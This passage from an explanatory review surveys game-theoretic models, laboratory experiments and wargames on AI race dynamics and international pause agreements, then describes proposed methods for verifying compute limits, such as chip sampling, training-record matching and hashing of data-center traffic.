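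A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month gap, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could not begin at the original price, but it could at half that price, where the critical window is 3.45 months. If the two countries are also equal in capability, the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If any lead were decisive, no finite amount of monitoring would deter cheating, because a secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately.

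The main example also depends on the assumption that there are always 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. Gan sets this figure directly, although he derives the time available to answer an advance by the follower. A fixed 12 months is generous because the leader's compute is growing too. If the leader needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to make its breakout decisive, the last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

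### Safety research and the fear of racing

An agreement could last longer if it also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with checks that they did. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement can then be sustained through month 25.5, and the benefit remains as long as the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

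Here verification helps one side catch the other, and it also lets the two countries agree to something that makes cooperation more valuable. The estimate is only illustrative, because it applies a reduction from a simulation to a level of risk that Gan chose.

The game also assumes that a mutual race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, whereas in the simulation racing from the start leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower can work this out, so the threat to restart does not deter it, and better monitoring does not help. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

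Fear of catastrophe can therefore weaken deterrence, even though it makes both countries want an agreement. When Gan assumes that unrestricted development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost extends it to month 5.3.

### What this means for Plan A

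Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in the main example. The comparison is rough, because the pause in the example begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's would begin once AI was about as good as the best human experts. In the model, research at that higher level is about ten times as fast for the same compute.

The two also differ on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. This breakout would fail if success meant reaching expert-level AI first. Alexander reports an estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive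 advantage. That would leave far more than 12 months to respond, if the estimate of the hidden compute is right.

Plan A deliberately allows compute to grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that growth in monitored data centers is easier to control than progress in algorithms, and that extra compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. The post also calls this compute "dry tinder" because it would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. The plan would therefore put new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could destroy its own data centers if the agreement collapsed, and neither could easily defend them. Both countries would then rely on smaller, agreed reserves of compute.

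This would help if the agreement ended openly, but a secret program would run on chips that inspectors had never found. As total compute grows, inspectors must account for a larger share of it to keep the hidden amount constant. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, the total would be 64 times as large after three years. Hiding 1.5% of it would then give a country nearly as much compute as the whole world had at the start. To prevent that growth, inspectors would have to cut the hidden share from 1.5% to about 0.02%.

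Plan A's preference for open research could also shorten the response window. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing all training code and algorithms would let a covert project use about 38% of overall AI progress, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. In Gan's model, halving how fast the follower learns from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so faster learning would presumably shorten it. The plan's defenders accept that covert projects would benefit because open research would let outsiders check safety claims and reduce the commercial reward for moving first.

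The co-author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement, or being on track to do so, at about 20%. Another member of the team puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that cheating may not be the main danger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly objects that monitoring cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting an agreement as technology, leadership and relative power change. Table 6 supports this. Suppose that, a year into the pause, both countries expected the leader to win 60% of control in a race instead of half. The follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the critical window would rise to 11.15 months. Only 8.61 months would be available, so the agreement would no longer be supportable even though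 neither country had cheated.

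## Models in which knowing more about a rival raises the danger

In the models discussed so far, accurate evidence about a rival either makes restraint easier or makes no difference. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race in which such evidence can do harm, because disaster is usually more likely when competitors know more about one another's ability to build AI.

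### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

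A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so teams do not care who wins when enmity is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when it is 1.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, called the capability range here. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners decides fewer races when the range is wide.

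Every team in this model must race and chooses only how careful to be, whereas the two sides in Tables 1 and 2 chose whether to race.

### Three levels of information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. An example is a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2.

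**No information.** Each team expects to win half the time. Suppose both take every precaution, and one considers lowering its safety level by 0.01. Its chance of winning would rise by about half a percentage point, which would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would also face a 1% chance of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which would lower that payoff by 0.005. Lowering safety brings no net gain, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

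Under **private information**, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A weak team has little to lose by being careless because it rarely wins, while a strong team has more reason to be careful because it will probably win anyway. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

**Public information.** The leader's safety level now depends on how far ahead it is. At an enmity of 1, the team in second place gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would drop every precaution for a chance to win, making its score equal to its full capability. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than the gap between its capability and the second team's. That gap is below 1 in three-quarters of races, and the overall risk of disaster is 42%.

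Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk. If it learns that its rival is at 1.3, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.3, it takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero. Public information makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer, and with these numbers the harm outweighs the benefit.

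### When enmity is low

With lower enmity, the team in second place has something to lose by overtaking. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team gets (1 − enmity) × s by letting the leader win. To overtake, it must lower its own safety level to just below s minus the gap, and that is also the most it can then expect to get. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s ≤ gap / enmity

so the leader chooses gap / enmity, or 1 if that is smaller. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

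Table 7. Chance of disaster with two teams

| Enmity | Capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, public information is safer than private information. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level that a given gap allows, up to the maximum of 1. With private information, the same halving raises a team's safety level by only a third, from 1/2 of its capability to 2/3. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer whenever the capability range is below about 1.67.

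Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and the capability range are both low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

### Races that depend partly on luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that real research is less predictable. In their version, two states compete, and a state with a given lead in score wins with probability

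1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

where exp is the exponential function. At a decisiveness of 0, each state wins half the time whatever its score. A lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 88% at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and the capability range is 1.44. Private information is the most dangerous case when decisiveness is below 6, and public information is when it is above 6. The two states' capabilities differ by 0.48 on average. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of that size would win about 95% of the time if both took equal precautions. Knowledge of a rival's capability therefore does more harm than good only when luck has very little effect on who wins.

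When two states know they are equally capable, a slight cut in one state's safety level raises its chance of winning in proportion to decisiveness. The formulas in Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that both states settle on a safety level of 2 / (decisiveness × enmity) or 1, whichever is smaller.

Table 8. Decisiveness and the danger of a close race (enmity 0.9, capability range 1.44)

| Decisiveness | Chance that an average lead wins | Chance of disaster between equal states |
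|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 0% |
| 4 | 87% | 44% |
| 6 | 95% | 63% |
| 10 | 99% | 78% |

States that know they are evenly matched become much more careful as luck matters more. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they expect to lose, and these states change their behavior more slowly as the role of luck grows.

(The harm from public information is not necessarily greatest in the most decisive races. With the values in this example, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both private and public information.)

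Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer, and the risk rises in all three information cases.

They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States went on to spend heavily and put less weight on safety. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capability could help early in the race but be dangerous near its end.

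The article's other historical examples concern what rivals knew about each other. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American buildup. But when the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States responded by speeding up its own program and launched a satellite four months later.

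These cases illustrate the model without testing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories, and building missiles faster does not necessarily mean building them with less care. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### Laggards that can afford to gamble

A close second is not always the most dangerous rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can learn more before they use a risky technology. Each state's knowledge rises at random through three levels, and each always knows the other's level. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would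 hurt the rival too. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology safely.

When enmity is moderate, or when the state that is behind has only weak technology, that state waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and its technology is fairly effective, it takes risks with the technology it already has. Catching up then makes it more cautious, because it can get the same performance with less danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) similarly reports that its 338 participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, though this result was exploratory.

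Enmity has a simpler effect in the draft. Raising it never reduces the risk, and often increases it.

Making the technology safer, on the other hand, can backfire. At an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues look at a race in which one state is ahead and vary the chance that deploying its most powerful version causes a disaster. Their figures are for the safest equilibrium available at each level of risk:

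- If the chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader does not.
- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. An agreement requiring joint safety research, like the one in Gan's model, could create the same problem if it collapsed when the technology was safe enough to tempt both sides but still dangerous.

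### Rivals that can respond

The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so they cannot adjust them after learning that a rival has advanced. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role when states interact over time and can make agreements and respond to each other's behavior.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and keeping pace with safety research is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

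Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys them. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The effect resembles the shrinking response window in Gan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's case, openness about capabilities helps sustain restraint.

The two results are compatible because the models give developers different options. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down but cannot exceed full speed by cutting precautions, while a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can cut precautions but cannot wait to see what its rival does. Real developers have all of these options, so the same disclosure could deter a secret advance and also show a leader how little time it can spare for safety.

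### Capability and compliance

All these models are about knowing a rival's capability, or something close to it, but to check an agreement, a government needs to know only whether its rival kept to a limit. How far the 2013 result applies to verifiable claims depends largely on this difference.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities between 0 and 3, and each knows only its own. Both then prove that they are below 2, without revealing their exact levels. Any team below 2 would already have set its safety level at half its capability, and the proof gives it no reason to change. It expects to lose to any stronger rival, so its choice depends on how rivals at or below its own level are distributed, and the team has learned nothing new about that distribution. The risk for such a pair stays at 33% after the proof. If the teams instead revealed their exact capabilities, the risk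 would rise to 42%.

A yes-or-no claim about a compute threshold works similarly. If B proves that it has done no training run above 10^26 FLOP, A does not learn whether B's largest run used 10^24 or 9.9 × 10^25. If B instead discloses its total training compute, A can compare that figure with its own. A may find that B is far behind and relax, or that B is almost level and cut its precautions. Disclosing the total could therefore set off the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe, which the yes-or-no claim mostly avoids. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked AI labs to try detailed compute accounting, which comes closer to disclosing a total.

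The harm that disclosing a compute total could do depends on how well compute predicts capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as a matter of resources, such as a state's economic output and military spending, so in their model a compute total would come close to revealing it. Armstrong and colleagues argue instead that AI developers know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work, and so do not really know their own capability. If that is still true, exchanging compute totals would reveal much less than the public-information case assumes. But if compute reliably determines who wins, a total reveals a great deal and a small lead in compute is probably also decisive, so disclosure would be most informative in the races where it is most dangerous.

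Even a yes-or-no claim can reveal information about a rival's compute. If A and B both train right up to the limit and prove that neither exceeded it, they also learn that they are roughly level. A series of claims about different thresholds would gradually narrow down the total. If B cannot prove that it stayed below the limit, A may conclude that B is ahead.

These dangers matter less while an agreement holds. If its limit is low enough to stop either side from building a dangerous system, neither can win an immediate prize by cutting corners on safety. But if the agreement collapsed, both sides would still know what they had learned about each other, and even while it held they might compete on work it allowed.

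The list of large clusters on which a threshold claim depends is a harder problem, because a rival that sees it learns roughly how much compute the prover could use if the race resumed. Plan A's chip inspections would give both countries much of this information. A neutral inspector could keep the list confidential, and some technical methods might prove a claim without revealing more, but either approach would have to convince a rival that could not see all the evidence.

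## Experiments and wargames on trust, monitoring and racing

An assurance game has two equilibria, and the models don't predict which one people will reach. Economists have studied this by paying volunteers to play such games. AI policy researchers have also run role-playing games in which teams act as governments and companies.

### Finding the better equilibrium

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) found that players who cannot talk to each other can miss an outcome they all prefer. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes this to strategic uncertainty: players do not know what the others will do. The same uncertainty could lead a side in Table 2 to race, because restraint may leave it with 0 while racing guarantees at least 1. Economists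 have disagreed about whether such failures are common or exceptional.

Talking can help. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let players send messages before they chose, although the messages did not bind anyone. In a game where one choice was less risky, as racing is in Table 2, Cooper and colleagues found that players always reached the better equilibrium when both could send a message, but not when only one could. A possible reason is that a player who hears a promise but cannot answer it does not know whether the sender trusts him. If so, one government's declaration about its compute might achieve much less than an exchange of declarations. (In the other kind of game they tested, messages from one player helped, and messages from both did not always reduce failures.)

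A promise may be less convincing in Table 2, because even a side that plans to race would promise restraint, since it gets 2 if its rival restrains and only 1 if its rival races. A claim that the rival can check does not have this weakness, but it covers only what the prover has done so far.

### Cooperation when cheating is hard to see

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to cheating in later rounds. Lasting cooperation and lasting conflict can then both be equilibria, even if each round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested how clearly players need to see each other's moves to keep cooperating.

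In the experiment, 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University played a game with C = 25, T = 28, R = 16 and S = 15. Each point was worth 1.7 cents, and players received between $20.20 and $36.55 in total. After every round there was a 90% chance that the game would continue, so a game lasted ten rounds on average. Players then started a new game with someone else.

In most sessions, players did not see their partner's move directly. Both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had. Aoyagi and Fréchette added random noise to this number and varied the amount between sessions. As an indication of the noise, the second column of Table 9 shows how often a player who had cooperated would wrongly accuse an honest partner if they treated every number below 19 as evidence of cheating. The last two columns show how much of the 9-point gain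 from mutual cooperation (C − R) players could sustain in theory, and how much they achieved after their first few games.

Table 9. Accuracy of monitoring and cooperation

| What players saw | Honest partners wrongly accused | Gain sustainable in theory | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Low noise | 18% | 95% | 77% |
| Medium noise | 39% | 49% | 70% |
| High noise | 45% | 0% | 47% |
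| Nothing | – | 0% | 27% |
| Exact move, but a new partner every round | – | 0% | 42% |

The first five rows have the same payoffs and the same chance of another round, so the differences between them come from what players could see. This is fairly direct evidence that better monitoring can produce cooperation, rather than just record cooperation that players had already decided on. Monitoring works by letting players respond to cheating. When players could see exactly what had happened, they cooperated 94% of the time after a round in which both had cooperated, but only 43% of the time after a round in which they had cooperated and their partner had cheated.

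High noise removed most of this benefit. A low number was then almost as likely after honest play as after cheating, so punishing low numbers would have done little to deter cheating. Players did about as well as people who met a new partner every round, and Aoyagi and Fréchette could not establish a difference.

Players also needed practice. All the groups started with nearly the same level of cooperation, which rose over later games where theory allowed cooperation and fell where it did not. By the last game, 85% of opening-round choices were cooperative in the three groups where theory allowed cooperation (the first three rows of Table 9), compared with 41% in the other three. Two governments in a race to superintelligence would not get several practice races with different rivals. The stakes were also tiny, since a player who cheated an honest partner gained 3 points, or about 5 cents.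 The experiment can show that people respond to the accuracy of monitoring, but the percentages in Table 9 are not estimates of what states would do.

### Apparent cheating that was only noise

An inspector's false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people react to similar errors. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. They earned $22 on average for about 90 minutes. In most sessions, the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players knew how often this happened and learned when their own move had been reversed, but they could not tell whether a partner who appeared to cheat had meant to.

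Even small error rates produce a lot of apparent cheating. If each move has a 1/8 chance of being reversed, two players who always mean to cooperate will get through eight rounds without a reversed move only 12% of the time. A player who never forgave a defection would end up in conflict with almost every honest partner.

Table 10 covers the sessions in which a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8. The last two columns show how often players kept cooperating after a partner's first apparent defection, and how often they went back to cooperating after starting to punish.

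Table 10. Errors and tolerance

| Chance that a move is reversed | Honest pairs with eight clean rounds | Cooperation in all rounds | Overlooked first defection | Resumed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 36% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 12% | 59% | 66% | 32% |

At an error rate of 1/16, players cooperated about as much as they did with no errors, because they became much more tolerant. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. At 1/8, tolerance no longer made up for the errors. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) also found that players who received imperfect information about each other used more lenient strategies, which reduced the effect of the noise.

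Tolerating apparent defections makes sense for a player who already trusts its partner. Suppose the error rate is 1/8 and A believes that B means to cooperate in 95% of rounds. An apparent defection is then an accident 73% of the time. If A believes B means to cooperate in only 80% of rounds, the chance of an accident falls to 36%, and cheating becomes the more likely explanation. Rivals who start out suspicious would therefore need more accurate inspections to avoid retaliating over mistakes.

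Cooperation also depended on the payoffs. At an error rate of 1/8, it fell from 59% to 32% when cooperating gave the partner 3 points instead of 8. With the smaller benefit, constant defection was the only equilibrium, the most common strategy and the one that earned the most.

A tolerant player can be exploited. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that someone who punishes only after two defections in a row does badly against a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating. Some players reported that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partner would blame the errors, but Fudenberg and colleagues did not find that a significant share of players used this strategy.

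Waiting for more evidence also requires a much higher rate of findings when time is short. In Gan's main example, 0.032 findings per month are just enough to deter cheating if a government responds to the first one. If it waited for a second finding, inspectors would need about 0.096 per month for the same deterrence, but neither country would accept more than 0.056. The patience that preserved cooperation in the laboratory would make this agreement unworkable, although it would also prevent some races that false alarms might start.

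Unlike an inspector's false alarm, a reversed move in this experiment directly left the partner with fewer points, so it resembles an unauthorized training run by part of a government or company. A false alarm does no harm until someone acts on it, which makes it more like the noisy number in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment.

### *Intelligence Rising*

In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent in a race to build AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

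Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from think tanks, university courses, AI companies and similar groups. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Five larger games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI.

Each turn covers two years. The teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep some secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The race ends when someone builds "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Another roll usually decides whether that AI is safe.

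Only a few games produced agreements to slow down or to build this AI jointly. Cooperation usually followed intervention from above, such as a government nationalizing its companies or partnering with them. The facilitators saw the best prospects where players recognized the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then signed a treaty with rigorous verification. Governments that waited until the last turns to negotiate usually failed to agree on terms.

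Even after the teams signed a treaty, at least one team with a large research program usually chose to defect. The facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and told the teams how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort had gone into verification. A defector may have wanted the prize for winning alone (T above C), or it may have expected the others to cheat and not wanted to be left behind (p below p*). Verification would help with the second problem even if nobody responded to a violation, but the facilitators do not distinguish between the two motives in their account.

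The games also cannot test whether verification works, because the facilitators wrote its effect into the rules. They do give some idea of whether players would ask for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, although secret research was common and many players knew the subject well.

Players sometimes paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, and these games often went better. But no team that was ready to deploy such a system delayed because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

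In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Katzke and Futerman expect a real rival to do the same, while Rendall and colleagues have doubts. The games are weak evidence for either view, since a player who starts a war suffers no real losses. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that every government will keep its independence whoever builds the technology first. Such a guarantee would raise S, the payoff to a side that restrains itself while its rival races, so each side would need less confidence in the other. But it would be very hard to verify in advance, because the winner could break the promise once it had the technology.

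Much of this depends on the judgment of three people who designed the game, ran it and then helped write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, which left players less time to build trust. Most games took place in Europe or North America, so the teams playing China mainly show what Western players think China would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The games are better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often that would happen.

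The approaching end of the game may also have contributed to the cheating, since a team that defects in the final turn does not have to deal with its rivals afterwards. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite a laboratory experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó in which people cooperated more when the game ended at random than when they knew its length. Competition between AI developers has so far had no fixed end. But if superintelligence gave its first owner a permanent advantage, there would be a last round, and the threat of losing future cooperation would deter cheating less as that round approached.

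## Which claims about compute can be checked, and how well

In Gan's model, governments can raise the chance of uncovering a secret program just by spending more. In practice, that chance depends on which claim inspectors are checking, and much of the equipment they would need exists only as a design.

### What inspectors have to establish

A government may want to know much more about a rival than how much compute it uses. The claims that verification could cover in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) include safety tests, test results and the uses of finished models. But even checking a rule about compute alone requires several kinds of evidence.

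Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into parts. Their report is a RAND working paper that has not gone through formal peer review. It deals with rules on large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- the prover's declarations are true, and the work it declared obeys the rule
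- the chips in its known data centers did no undeclared work
- it has no hidden data centers, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to break the rule

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and one party declares a single run of 5 × 10^25. Inspectors could repeat parts of that run to confirm its size. To rule out an undeclared run above the limit, they would also need to know what the party's chips did for the rest of the year and whether it has other chips.

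B can prove that it carried out a run by producing the model and the records. It has no similar evidence that a run never happened, so it has to account for all the chips that could have done it. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40% of that speed, about 7,900 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so inspectors would have to account for all but about 7,900 of B's chips. If the limit on a run were 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for all but about 79. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in four proposed agreements.

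Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, outside devices that copy the data passing between chips, outside devices that measure physical quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully built, each layer could check compliance without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

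### Matching chips to training records

An early design for the technical layers came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is the name of a language model.) It relies on the fact that a chip has to hold a model's weights in its memory while training it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns. The scheme works as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
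2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the owner supplies the matching training record, and the two sides check that repeating the training would have produced those weights.
4. Countries that make chips track each one from the factory, so that an owner cannot keep some off the list.

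The owner would give inspectors hashes of the weights and training data, so inspectors would not have to see either. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and nobody can work out the file from the hash alone. Changing the file changes the hash, so the owner could not later substitute a different file.

Random sampling suits this task because a large training run needs many chips. If 1% of the chips took part in a prohibited run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the owner had 100,000 chips or a million. But a chip missing from the list can't be sampled, so the scheme needs the tracking in step 4.

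Shavit offered this as a set of problems to solve, not a finished system. One problem is preventing an owner from inventing a false training record that leads to the same weights. Another is that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods and places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. Counting operations on the chip itself also needs more research. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and they would do little to stop an owner from falsifying the count.

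Cloud companies can already make a rough guess at whether a job is training, using software that analyzes the power use, network traffic and chip activity they record for billing and maintenance. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Even if customers were honest, software that wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs would give inspectors 50 false alarms to investigate for every 1,000 permitted jobs they screened.

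### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

If a chip reports its owner's compute use, two governments that distrust each other must both be able to trust the chip. The government doing the checking may suspect that the other has altered it, and the government being checked may suspect that the other has built in a way to steal secrets. A malicious change to a chip's circuits can be almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope, so some researchers have moved the checks outside the chip.

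*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device would hash all data passing in and out. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the prover would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and compare the results.

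Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Simple glass splitters would give each side an identical copy of the light signal, so the prover could confirm that the verifier was receiving only hashes. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device used, so that neither could hide a message in them.

The device would make it hard for the prover to get a secretly trained model out of the data center, but it would not stop the training run itself. A short result, such as the answer to a research question, might still get out, and Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to try to block every bit. They leave detecting secret work inside the cluster to other tools.

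The largest leak they identify comes from the AI's own answers. Repeating a computation sometimes gives a slightly different result, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and the party being inspected could use that tolerance to hide data in the answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives the same result under the same conditions would prevent most of this leakage. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software for one of its large models in 2026.

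Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that does parts of the job at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

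### A complete system for distrustful states

Cankaya also wrote *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft that fits such devices into a larger system. The auditing computers would sit inside the prover's data center, cut off from outside networks. There would be at least three sets of them, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No finding could leave until all the sets agreed on it, and a finding might contain only hashes of the suspicious data.

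The system would use existing types of equipment and work with chips already in service. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be installed within weeks or months. These are design goals, since nobody has built the whole system.

Checking a small random sample would keep the cost down. Table 11 shows how likely a sample is to include at least one false record.

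Table 11. Records checked and the chance of finding a false one

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

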